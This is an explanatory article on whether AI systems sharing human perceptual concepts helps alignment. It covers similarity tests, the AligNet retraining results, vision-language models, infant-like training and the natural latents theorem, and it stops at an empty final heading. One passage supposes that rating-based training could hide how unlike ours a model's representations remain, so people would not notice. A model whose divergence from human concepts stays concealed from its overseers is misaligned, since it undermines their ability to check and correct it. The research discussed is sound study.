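# Why a match between human and AI perceptual concepts might matter for alignment

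## What does it mean for a person and an AI to share perceptual concepts?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend and in keeping with what people value. Some alignment researchers study whether an AI system divides what it sees into the same colours, objects, parts and kinds as a person does, and whether its safety depends on this. In one test from cognitive science, people look at photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat and say which fits least with the others. Most people pick the starfish. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, report that most vision models (programs that process images) pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

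A model can be very good at recognising objects and still fail to capture how they are alike. Lampinen and Greff point out that a system that identifies hundreds of makes of car may not capture that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal.

### The main terms

A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a vector, which is its internal representation of the picture. The vector can be thought of as a point in a space of many dimensions, where two pictures of sheep lie close together and far from a picture of a cake. People have representations too, in their patterns of brain activity, but researchers mostly infer them from behaviour.

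Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three main options: a mental representation, an ability, or an abstract object. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an account on which a concept is a body of information that a thinker uses to categorise things and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept *cat* can pick out cats and expects them to have claws. This account is the most convenient for comparing people with machines, because researchers can check whether a machine categorises and infers the way people do without first settling whether it has a mind.

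A perceptual concept is a category or dimension tied closely to what the senses deliver, such as a colour, a shape, an object part or a visible kind of thing. A value-relevant concept is one that people use in judging what is good, bad, allowed or owed, such as harm, consent or fairness. Most value-relevant concepts are abstract. Perceptual and abstract are two ends of a scale, and psychologists measure something close to that scale by asking people to rate single words from 1 (very abstract) to 5 or 7 (very concrete). According to *Beyond concreteness*, an article on word meaning, raters agree that *table* and *banana* are concrete and that *freedom* and *justice* are abstract, but they disagree about words in the middle, such as *game*, which some take to mean a physical activity and others take more abstractly. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* provide a related measure, rating about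 40,000 English words by how strongly people experience each concept through the senses and through action. Abstract and concrete concepts also differ in how far they depend on social interaction, as *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task* notes. A scale suits a concept like harm better than two separate categories would, because harm includes both visible wounds and breaches of trust, which can't be seen.

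An agent's ontology is the full set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Two ontologies can use the same word for very different concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who both speak of "motion", which covers changes of quality for the Aristotelian and the mechanics of projectiles for the Newtonian. Oversight means people checking, understanding and correcting what an AI does.

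### How to measure a match

The odd-one-out test suits the comparison because people and models can both take it. A person clicks on one of three pictures, while researchers calculate a model's answer from its vectors for those pictures. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) find the pair of vectors with the highest cosine similarity and count the remaining picture as the odd one out. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

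Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model holds only two numbers for each picture. One number stands for how far the shape is that of a furry four-legged animal, the other for how warm and grainy the colouring and texture are. Let the fox be (1, 2), the starfish (0, 1) and the cat (2, 1). Then:

- fox and starfish: (1×0 + 2×1) / (√5 × 1) = 0.89
- fox and cat: (1×2 + 2×1) / (√5 × √5) = 0.80
- starfish and cat: (0×2 + 1×1) / (1 × √5) = 0.45

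Fox and starfish are the closest pair, so the cat is the odd one out. Doubling the first number in every vector makes body shape count for more, and the three similarities become 0.71, 0.86 and 0.24. Fox and cat are now closest, and the starfish is the odd one out, as it is for most people. Only the weighting has changed, since the model has learned nothing new about the animals.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and their co-authors also use the three similarities to measure confidence, turning them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each similarity and dividing by the sum of the three results. With the original vectors, the probability of being the odd one out is 39% for the cat, 36% for the starfish and 25% for the fox, which is close to an even split.

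A model's score is the share of triplets on which its pick agrees with a person's. Random guessing scores 33%. No model can expect a perfect score, because the test has no correct answer and people choose differently. Given a knife, a table and a candelabra, for example, it is hard to say which is the odd one out. Much of this research uses THINGS, a dataset built on pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Its makers collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated from the variation in answers that the best achievable accuracy is about 67%. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the size of the full collection as 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people. These responses cover less than 0.5% of the possible triplets, since 1,854 pictures can form more than a billion.

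A fuller comparison, called representational similarity analysis, uses every pair of pictures. Researchers put the person's similarities in one table, called a similarity matrix, and the model's in another, then measure how well the two tables agree. Suppose the example also includes a tan armchair with the vector (−1, 1), and a person has rated how alike each pair is from 0 to 1.

| Pair | Person's rating | Person's rank | Model's cosine | Model's rank | Squared difference in rank |
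|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox, cat | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| fox, starfish | 0.50 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| starfish, cat | 0.45 | 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 1 |
| cat, armchair | 0.20 | 4 | −0.32 | 6 | 4 |
| fox, armchair | 0.15 | 5 | 0.32 | 5 | 0 |
| starfish, armchair | 0.10 | 6 | 0.71 | 3 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where Σd² is the sum of the last column and n is the number of pairs. Here that is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. Identical orderings would give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and exactly reversed ones −1. More than half of the disagreement comes from one pair, the starfish and the armchair, which have little in common except their colouring. Ranks are useful because a person's 0.9 and a model's 0.8 are not on the same scale. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) prefer Spearman's measure for that reason in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations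 across Abstraction Levels*, which introduced the AligNet method for retraining vision models on human-like judgments.

Any such score depends on which pictures are used. In ordinary photographs shape and texture go together, so a person who relies on shape and a model that relies on texture can agree most of the time and look better matched than they are. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, recommend varied test sets that include images made to separate such features.

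### Sensations, structure and categories

When someone claims that an AI and a person "match", the claim may be about sensory input, similarity structure or categories.

The oldest worry about shared perceptual concepts is that sensory experience may differ. Locke asked whether what looks red to one person might look green to another. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a hard problem in philosophy but a harmless one in practice, provided that both people find red closer to purple than to green. If colours are represented as vectors, two people can have different vectors for red and still understand each other, as long as the distances between colours are the same. Language models are a more extreme case because they receive text and no light. *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths) describes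 a study that gave language models pairs of colours as hex codes, the six-character codes that web designers use, and asked how similar the colours were. In the paper's example, the answer for a red and a purple is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can put the model's answers in a similarity matrix and compare it with a human one.

Similarity structure is what such matrices capture, and researchers usually have it in mind when they speak of representational alignment.

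A model can share people's categories without sharing their sense of how similar those categories are. It may sort every photograph correctly into foxes, starfish and cats and still place the fox nearer to the starfish than to the cat. In tests that Muttenthaler, Greff and their co-authors ran, one image classifier agreed with people on 94% of triplets that depended on a category boundary. On triplets of broadly different things, unmodified models agreed with people between 36% and 57% of the time. A person and a model can also use the same label for different categories. Rane, Sucholutsky and their co-authors cite a classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures.

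### Agreeing on likeness and agreeing on values

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The paper separates this from value alignment, the further goal of building a model that fits human values. A poacher and a gamekeeper, for example, may sort the animals of a wood in the same way but want opposite things for them. The paper adds that matching representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for matching outputs. Two sorting programs, for instance, can return the same list by different procedures.

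Oktar and colleagues make a similar distinction between divergence, which is judging the same thing differently, and misalignment, which is representing it differently. Early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the solar system represented it very differently from those who put the Sun there, but both groups predicted nearly the same positions for the planets. Oktar and colleagues see a similar danger in training that rewards a language model for answers people rate highly. This training reduces divergence in the model's outputs, but its representations may remain unlike ours, and without visible disagreements people would have little chance of noticing.

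### The argument, and an early version of it

The argument that a perceptual match matters for alignment starts from low-level concepts. If an AI picks out roughly the same objects, colours, parts and kinds as people do, then its world model, the internal picture it uses to predict what will happen, has pieces that correspond to human words or can be combined to represent what those words refer to. People can then translate the world model, which should make oversight easier. If a household robot's model contains something that corresponds to "child" and something that corresponds to "stove", the robot can report that the child is near the stove, and an engineer who inspects its internal states can recognise the same fact there. Teaching values should also become easier. A person who gives a few examples of dangerous situations can expect the robot to extend them as another person would,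 because the robot and people see the same situations as similar.

The last link has had the most explicit defence. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) argue that what people value, and are even capable of valuing, depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. *Concept Alignment* gives the example of a young child who watches someone pour the same amount of juice into a short wide glass and a tall thin one. The child lacks the adult concept of volume and believes the tall glass holds more, so the child and an adult may both want a fair division and still fail to agree on one. This argument concerns concepts in general, and volume is already some way from raw perception. The perceptual version is narrower and relies on the idea that words grounded in common experience, such as "apple", give two parties a place to start.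 Rane, Sucholutsky and their co-authors concede that even between people such grounding often fails to settle what *love* or *democracy* means, though they think talking through the difference helps.

In 2015, Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposed an early way to give an AI human-like concepts. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* announcement, Sotala's *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* starts from the problem that an AI might have to act on notions such as well-being and rights, which nobody can define formally. Sotala reviewed evidence that the human brain generates its concepts by a fairly limited set of rules. If it does, engineers might build an AI that uses similar rules and so learns similar concepts. The abstract also lists obstacles, including that human thought is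 embodied and that concepts are social.

In *Concept Safety* (April 2015), Sotala explored a related possibility, that there may be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task. If so, people and machines would arrive at similar concepts without anyone copying the brain. Word vectors offered some encouragement, because programs that had learned only simple language tasks placed words so that the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Sotala granted that these programs had learned from human sentences, which already carry human concepts. In the comments below the post, Sotala added that the idea also assumes that the same organisation is best for living cells and digital computers, and that evolution brought the brain close to it.

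The post also proposes testing whether a person and an AI share concepts by recording the person's brain activity and the AI's internal activity for many of the same concepts, then checking whether the two sets line up in a shared space. A similar approach has worked between people. In a 2011 experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues, a classifier trained on other participants' brain responses to written words could tell, for 8 of 12 people, whether a new participant was looking at a drawing of a tool or of a dwelling. Sotala suggested that one could also train an AI under the constraint that a classifier built on human brain data must be able to find the AI's concepts. He presented these ideas as part of a strategy, not a complete solution, and a later post in the series discussed concepts an AI might form that no human has.

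The opposing argument is that human values depend on abstract, social concepts such as harm, consent and fairness, and that agreement about colours, shapes and animals does not settle how to apply those concepts. An AI could then see the world much as people do and still misjudge what matters to them, so a perceptual match would do little for alignment.

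## How closely do current models match human perception, and where do they differ?

Vision models agree closely with people about which pictures belong to the same category, but much less about how broad categories relate to one another. The most detailed measurements of this gap come from the AligNet study (*Nature*, November 2025), in which Muttenthaler and colleagues tested several kinds of model and then retrained them to narrow it.

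### The AligNet experiment

The simplest way to bring a model closer to human judgments would be to train it on them. The THINGS collection holds millions of odd-one-out choices, but they cover fewer than 2,000 pictures. Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful models trained directly on so small a set overfit to those pictures and forget many of their earlier skills.

Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore built a stand-in for the human participants, which they call the teacher. They took SigLIP-So400m, a vision model trained on images paired with text, and replaced each output vector *x* with *Wx* + *b*, where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a fixed shift. They chose *W* and *b* so that the new vectors predicted people's choices on THINGS, including how divided people were likely to be over each triplet. A penalty kept *W* close to a plain rescaling so that images that had been close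 together stayed close. The adjustment raised the model's agreement with people from 44% to 62% of THINGS triplets, not far below the 67% ceiling.

The teacher could then judge pictures that no participant had seen. The researchers took about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and clustered them by the teacher's vectors. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each possible answer.

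Finally, they trained other models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* stands for the teacher's three probabilities and *q* for the student's. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.19. It falls to zero when the two sets are equal. A student trained this way learns the teacher's uncertainty as well as its choices.

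To test the students, the team collected Levels, a new set of odd-one-out choices by 473 people on ImageNet pictures, with five people judging each triplet. Coarse-grained triplets show three pictures from different categories, and fine-grained triplets show three from the same category. Class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. For five models of the same size, the table shows the percentage of triplets on which the model picked the same picture as most people, before and after AligNet training.

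| Model and its original training | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B: sorting photographs into labelled categories | 36 → 68 | 46 → 60 | 89 → 94 |
| CapPa: writing captions | 43 → 66 | 49 → 60 | 70 → 93 |
| SigLIP: matching images to text | 47 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 82 → 94 |
| DINOv1: images without labels | 52 → 66 | 63 → 63 | 90 → 94 |
| DINOv2: a larger set of images without labels | 57 → 69 | 58 → 62 | 90 → 93 |
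| Agreement between people | 62 | 66 | 89 |
| Random guessing | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The ordinary classifier, ViT-B, did little better than guessing on coarse-grained triplets. Its original vectors for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. After retraining, the lizard vectors were closer to those for other animals.

The retrained models score higher than people on coarse-grained triplets, but this doesn't mean their judgments are more human. Each person's choice is compared with the majority of the other four people, while the model's choice is compared with the majority of all five. If four people pick the starfish and one picks the cat, a model that picks the starfish scores 100% on that triplet, while the people average 80%. A score of 69% therefore means that the model predicts the typical answer better than a single person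 does.

Levels uses pictures from the same collection as the training triplets, so results on other material matter too. In one older experiment, people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. Retraining raised ViT-B's rank correlation with those arrangements from 0.06 to 0.75. The retrained models' uncertainty also came closer to people's. On coarse-grained triplets, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

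### How much of the gain comes from human judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher not fitted to human choices. Its students scored between 49% and 56% on coarse-grained triplets, 10 to 19 points below students of the fitted teacher. For some models, such as SigLIP and DINOv2, most of the improvement therefore depends on human data. But ViT-B rose from 36% to 56% without that data, simply by copying a stronger model.

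They also tried the linear adjustment alone, without retraining the model underneath. This raised SigLIP from 47% to 68%, as much as the full procedure did, but ViT-B only from 36% to 41%. SigLIP apparently encoded the information that people use but weighted it wrongly, much like the made-up model in the fox and starfish example. ViT-B seems to have needed deeper changes, since reweighting can't supply information that a model never encoded in a usable form.

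The retrained models also became better at ordinary vision tasks. In one-shot learning, a model sees a single labelled example of each category and must then classify new pictures. AligNet training improved results in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and it made DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds 2.7 times as high. The team also tested the models under distribution shift, where the pictures a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to classify poodles and German shepherds. In the main results, every model improved on all four of these benchmarks. On a set of natural photographs that tend to fool models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

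These gains are weaker evidence for the value of human-like perception than they first appear, because students of the unfitted teacher also got most of the one-shot improvement. The paper attributes this improvement largely to the teacher model and the training method. Fitting the teacher to human data added a small but statistically significant further gain. The evidence on distribution shift is somewhat stronger, because several students outperformed their teacher on one benchmark. The paper interprets this as a sign that the human data contributed more there.

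### Visual resemblance and similarity of meaning

In the introduction to the AligNet paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues write that models capture the similarities people see among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, and fail mainly on broader relations. The paper's own table seems to contradict the claim about closely related things, and they describe most of the original models' fine-grained scores as poor, with DINOv1 the exception.

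The claim about local structure holds as a comparison between fine-grained and coarse-grained triplets. ViT-B covered 39% of the distance from random guessing to human agreement on fine-grained triplets, but only 10% on coarse-grained ones. CapPa, SigLIP and DINOv1 also did relatively better on the fine-grained triplets, though DINOv2 did not. The class-boundary results support a different claim, that models place pictures of the same category near each other. A model can do that well and still arrange the pictures within a category differently from people.

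Researchers use "fine-grained" both for small differences in appearance and for small differences in kind, which causes much of the remaining confusion. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, 2026) contrasts fine-grained perceptual alignment with coarse-grained semantic alignment, and finds that only the coarse-grained kind is associated with features people can interpret. The common tests range from those about appearance to those about meaning.

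| Test | What people compare | What mostly decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BAPPS | two distorted versions of a small image patch with the original | visible damage |
| NIGHTS | two variations of a picture with the original | pose, layout, shape and colour |
| Levels, fine-grained | three pictures from one category | small differences of look or kind |
| Levels, class-boundary | two pictures from one category, one from another | category membership |
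| THINGS and Levels, coarse-grained | three different kinds of thing | how the kinds relate |

BAPPS contains about 484,000 judgments, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). *Beginning with You* (2025) explains that the pictures in a NIGHTS triplet have roughly the same content, so recognizing the objects gives little help. The judgments in Levels may not be purely semantic, despite their "semantic" label, because the instructions let participants use either perceptual or semantic features.

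A model can improve at one end of this range and barely change at the other. AligNet training raised ViT-B's coarse-grained score by 32 points, but no model's score on any part of BAPPS changed by as much as two points. A good result on distorted patches is therefore weak evidence of whether a model groups spiders with buffaloes or with grass.

Current models match human vision unevenly, even on its most basic properties. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human* (2025) compares models with people on simple patterns of varying contrast. Some versions of DINOv2 and of OpenCLIP, an image-text model, closely resembled people when the contrast was easy to see, but showed little resemblance near the limit of what people can detect.

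Human similarity judgments also change with context, which a single score leaves out. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. People who also saw a picture of a deer picked the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. The researchers added a component that uses the extra picture to reweight the features used to compare the other three. It improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%, and it helped AligNet-trained models as well as the originals.

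*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) tests similarity judgments about one aspect of a picture at a time. Two widely used measures, LPIPS and DreamSim, give the same similarity whichever aspect is being compared, and they scored 46.2% and 50.5%. Training on judgments about particular aspects reduced the gap to the human consensus on an odd-one-out task from 9.1% to 2.8%.

### Very coarse training labels

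A model can also match people without training on similarity judgments. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, asked how detailed a model's training labels need to be. They passed the ImageNet photographs through an existing model and found the directions along which the resulting vectors varied most. Splitting the photographs at the midpoint of the first direction gave two classes, and each further direction doubled the number. They then trained networks from scratch to predict these classes and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000 categories.

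A network trained on eight coarse classes matched human similarity judgments on THINGS better than one trained on 1,000 categories, as measured by rank correlation, and its match was closer for 82% of the objects. It also matched people better than every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP, an image-text model, and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Coarse training on 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the collection, still gave a closer match than 1,000-category training on the whole collection. The comparison covered supervised, self-supervised and image-text models but not AligNet, so it doesn't show whether coarse training or AligNet gives the closer match.

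Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest this may be because standard training rewards a model for telling similar categories apart but does little to shape how it arranges distant ones. A network trained on eight broad classes has to learn the large divisions first. When Mehta and Bonner plotted their network's vectors, animals, food and vehicles formed distinct groups, as they do in the human data. In the 1,000-category network, they were more spread out.

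How the images are divided into classes matters, as well as the number of classes. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values, which reflect properties such as brightness, resembled activity in higher visual areas of the brain less than an untrained network did. The researchers also defined classes by hand, combining three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or not, and indoors or outdoors. Networks trained on these classes matched human similarity judgments better than 1,000-category networks did, though slightly less well than networks whose classes came from CLIP.

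This gives only limited support to Sotala's suggestion that there may be one best way to organise a given kind of data. Hand-made classes are no evidence for it, because people chose them, and CLIP learned from text that people wrote. The better evidence is that Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends when the classes came from DINOv3, which learns without labels, but the photographs it learned from still reflect what people chose to photograph.

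Training may hardly matter for the simplest visual features. Trained networks matched the early visual areas of the human brain about as well as an untrained one did, and the untrained network was the best match for the first visual area of macaques. Mehta and Bonner attribute this to the networks' structure, which combines nearby parts of an image even before training.

### Language

Models that learn from both pictures and text can come close to the dimensions that people perceive. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 360 photographs of rocks, which vary in many ways that most people have no words for. The researchers asked several vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. They used the ratings to build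 an eight-dimensional map in which similar rocks lie close together, then rotated and stretched the map to fit human ratings of properties such as lightness and grain size.

The correlation between OpenAI's GPT-4o and people was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for the difference between red and green. The red-green correlation was 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, another vision-language model, and close to zero for an ordinary image classifier. Using a map with ten dimensions raised GPT-4o's red-green correlation to 0.80, so its ratings did contain the missing colour information.

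The method can stretch each dimension separately, so it tests whether a model has the same dimensions as people, regardless of how much weight it gives each one. This makes it more lenient than an odd-one-out test and arguably more informative, since even two people who notice the same properties can rank them differently.

Sanders and colleagues then used the maps to predict how people sort rocks into ten geological types. Their formula assumes that people assign a new rock to the type whose remembered examples it most resembles, and that similarity falls exponentially with distance on the map. Maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's choices better than a map built from human similarity ratings. The researchers suggest that the models capture a cleaner version of human perception. But most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so part of the models' advantage may come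 from having more data.

Training on text has not removed models' difficulty with broad categories. SigLIP, which learned from text, still scored 47% on coarse-grained Levels triplets, below DINOv2, which was trained without text. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that two vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55% and 61% on these triplets. They stress that both fall short of AligNet models, but 61% is almost exactly the rate at which people agree with one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 61% on fine-grained triplets and 90% on class-boundary ones, so by mid-2025 a general-purpose model was already near the human level on all three types without special retraining.

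Combining pictures and text can also lower agreement. *Aligned Machine* (2026) measures how often models that turn their input into vectors agree with human comparative judgments. Text-only models agreed with people 57% to 69% of the time, while models that handle several kinds of input agreed 52% to 57% of the time.

### Human-like visual experience

Children learn to see from a few years of continuous, messy visual experience, mostly without labels. If people's concepts come from that experience, a model trained on similar data might learn similar concepts.

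*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, in which Vong and colleagues trained a model called CVCL in 2024 on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with the speech the child heard. The model learned to connect some words with the right objects, though Vong and Lake later raised questions about how robust and general such learning is.

Later projects use more video from more children. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) draws on recordings of three infants between about 6 and 32 months old. It keeps 138 of 478 hours, partly by using an existing model to discard clips in which the speech did not fit the picture. That filter makes learning easier but adds knowledge that no infant has. *EgoBabyVLM* trains two types of model on BabyView, a collection of more than 800 hours from 31 children, and compares them with models trained on adult head-camera video and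 instructional video.

The human eye sees sharply only near the centre of its view. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* by blurring the edges of head-camera video, and their models learned better representations of objects.

In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to much more video, about 3,600 hours from adults' head cameras, or roughly five months of visual experience. They predicted where the wearer was looking in each frame, cropped the picture around that point, and trained a model to give similar vectors to views a few seconds apart. Compared with training on whole frames, this raised one network's average accuracy at recognising individual objects from 59% to 67%, and at telling apart closely related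 kinds, such as models of car, from 34% to 38%. Recognition of whole scenes did not improve, and in another network it fell from 44% to 40%, probably because the crop removes the background.

The same training also gave similar vectors to objects found in the same place, such as a kitchen. The paper treats this as one aspect of human object knowledge, but it compares the vectors with counts of which objects appear together in photographs, not with people's similarity judgments. The models also learn far less efficiently than people. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, a model's top five guesses included the correct answer barely 40% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

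Most of these experiments test whether a model can recognise or name objects, not whether it organises them as people do. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) comes closer to testing this because it also examines whether models with infant-like training rely on shape or texture.

The AligNet team (Muttenthaler and colleagues) tested an ecological approach against human similarity judgments, using models trained on Ecoset. Ecoset's designers chose its 565 categories in the hope that models trained on them would reflect human perception better than models trained on ImageNet's 1,000. The team reports that Ecoset models had severe difficulty matching people. On coarse-grained triplets, the four models they tried scored between 43% and 46%, compared with 62% agreement between people.

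The detailed results are more favourable to Ecoset than that verdict. On coarse-grained triplets, the same four network designs scored between 36% and 46% when trained on ImageNet, and three of the four scored higher when trained on Ecoset. Ecoset's clearest weakness was at class boundaries, where one design scored 64% with Ecoset and 92% with ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that ImageNet does better overall because it has more categories. However, Mehta and Bonner's eight-class networks matched people better with far fewer categories, which counts against that explanation, at least for broad similarities. Ecoset is also a weak test of human-like experience because it consists of labelled still photographs, which lack the continuity of what a child sees.

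## When can one agent's concepts be translated into another's?

To read a human concept off an AI's internal state, an engineer must be able to translate the values of the AI's inner variables into that concept. For example, the engineer must be able to work out from those values whether the AI takes the bicycle in front of it to be red. Good predictions don't guarantee that such a translation exists, because two models can make exactly the same predictions with different inner variables.

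### Same predictions, different variables

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) credits the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising this problem, known as indeterminacy. In a mild case, two programs predict the readings of two thermometers. One stores the two temperatures, 20 and 10 degrees, and the other stores their average, 15, and their difference, 10. The programs make the same predictions, but simple arithmetic converts one set of variables into the other.

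Neural networks can differ in this mild way. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes several training runs of the same autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and then reconstructs the picture from them. Each run arranged the same handwritten digits differently, but the arrangements were nearly identical after a rotation or reflection.

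Translation is harder in other cases. Factor analysis explains many measurements, such as scores on a set of tests, by a few unobserved factors. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, finds that these factors remain partly undetermined even when their number is known and their rotation is fixed. Peeters treats factor analysis as a minimal model of generative neural networks, so larger networks may have the same problem.

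Translation can also be too easy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues showing that researchers can find any suitable algorithm inside a network if they can use any mapping. A mapping that is complicated enough does much of the computation itself. The paper accepts that such mappings show that a network implements an algorithm, but adds that people usually want more from an explanation. Knowing which algorithm a network really uses should help predict its behaviour on a new version of the task.

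### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In his natural abstraction hypothesis, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same summaries of the world, and that most human concepts are such summaries. Each one keeps the information about a part of the world that matters far away from that part. The speed of a rotating gear is an example. Anyone can estimate it from any small patch of the gear, while the motion of a single atom matters to almost nobody. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of this research, points out that the hypothesis also needs these summaries to be distinct, so that minds track the gear's speed and its temperature rather than arbitrary mixtures of the two.

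Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the likely meanings. Engineers can also merge separately trained neural networks, which suggests that the networks represent things similarly. Erik and colleagues find the evidence on networks more mixed. Different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently, and in one study of a mathematical task, networks with the same design and the same order of training data still learned different representations. Networks that do agree have mostly learned from photographs and text produced by humans, as Sotala's word vectors had.

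*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a more basic objection, that minds share concepts because the minds are alike. In its example, two players see the same grid of 36 black and white pixels. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a white rim around a black square. With limited memory, the first player would probably form the concept "top half" and the second "outer rim". Wentworth replied in the comments that the hypothesis concerns agents with fairly general abilities, who need nearly all the natural concepts in their environment. Such agents don't need to have similar senses. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew.

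### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem addresses a narrower question by giving conditions under which one agent can be sure of a translation, whatever concepts the other agent uses.

Alice and Bob each have a model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two parts of a picture or two batches of measurements. Each model also contains a latent, an unobserved variable that explains how the observables are related. Alice's latent is *A* and Bob's is *B*. The theorem uses three conditions and assumes that both agents divide the observables in the same way.

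- **Agreement on observables.** Both models give every pair of values the same probability, so P(x₁, x₂) is the same for Alice and Bob.
- **Mediation.** Once the latent is known, the observables carry no further information about each other. For Alice, P(x₁, x₂ | a) = P(x₁ | a) × P(x₂ | a), and the same holds for Bob with *b* in place of *a*.
- **Redundancy.** Each observable alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, so *A* = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

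A latent that meets both the mediation and the redundancy conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one chunk gives almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

The central step in the proof is a result called "mediator determines redund", where a redund is a variable that satisfies redundancy. Suppose *A* can be red or blue, and Bob's latent has some value *b*. Let *p* be the probability of red given *b*. Alice can compute the colour from X₁ or from X₂, and the two answers always match, so the probability that both are red is also *p*. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given *b*, so that probability must equal *p* × *p*. The only solutions to *p* = *p*² are 0 and 1, so Bob's latent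 determines the colour, even if Bob has never thought about colour.

This guarantee holds only for natural latents. Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation, including X₁ itself or X₂ itself. So if Alice wants *A* to be computable from whatever Bob uses, it must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain much information that Alice's lacks, and Alice may be unable to recover it. But if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

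Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. H(*A* | *B*) stands for the average uncertainty about *A* that remains once *B* is known. If Bob's latent leaves *m* bits of dependence between the observables unexplained, and either observable leaves at most *r* bits of uncertainty about *A*, then

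H(*A* | *B*) ≤ *m* + 2*r*.

The paper defines redundancy fairly strictly, and Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a looser definition, which they call stochastic. *Natural Latents*, the post that accompanies the paper, explains that the looser kind gives a less satisfying guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a latent of the looser kind exists, a comparable stricter one exists too. They couldn't repair a flaw in their first proof, but a year later a note on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a new one.

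### A red or blue bicycle

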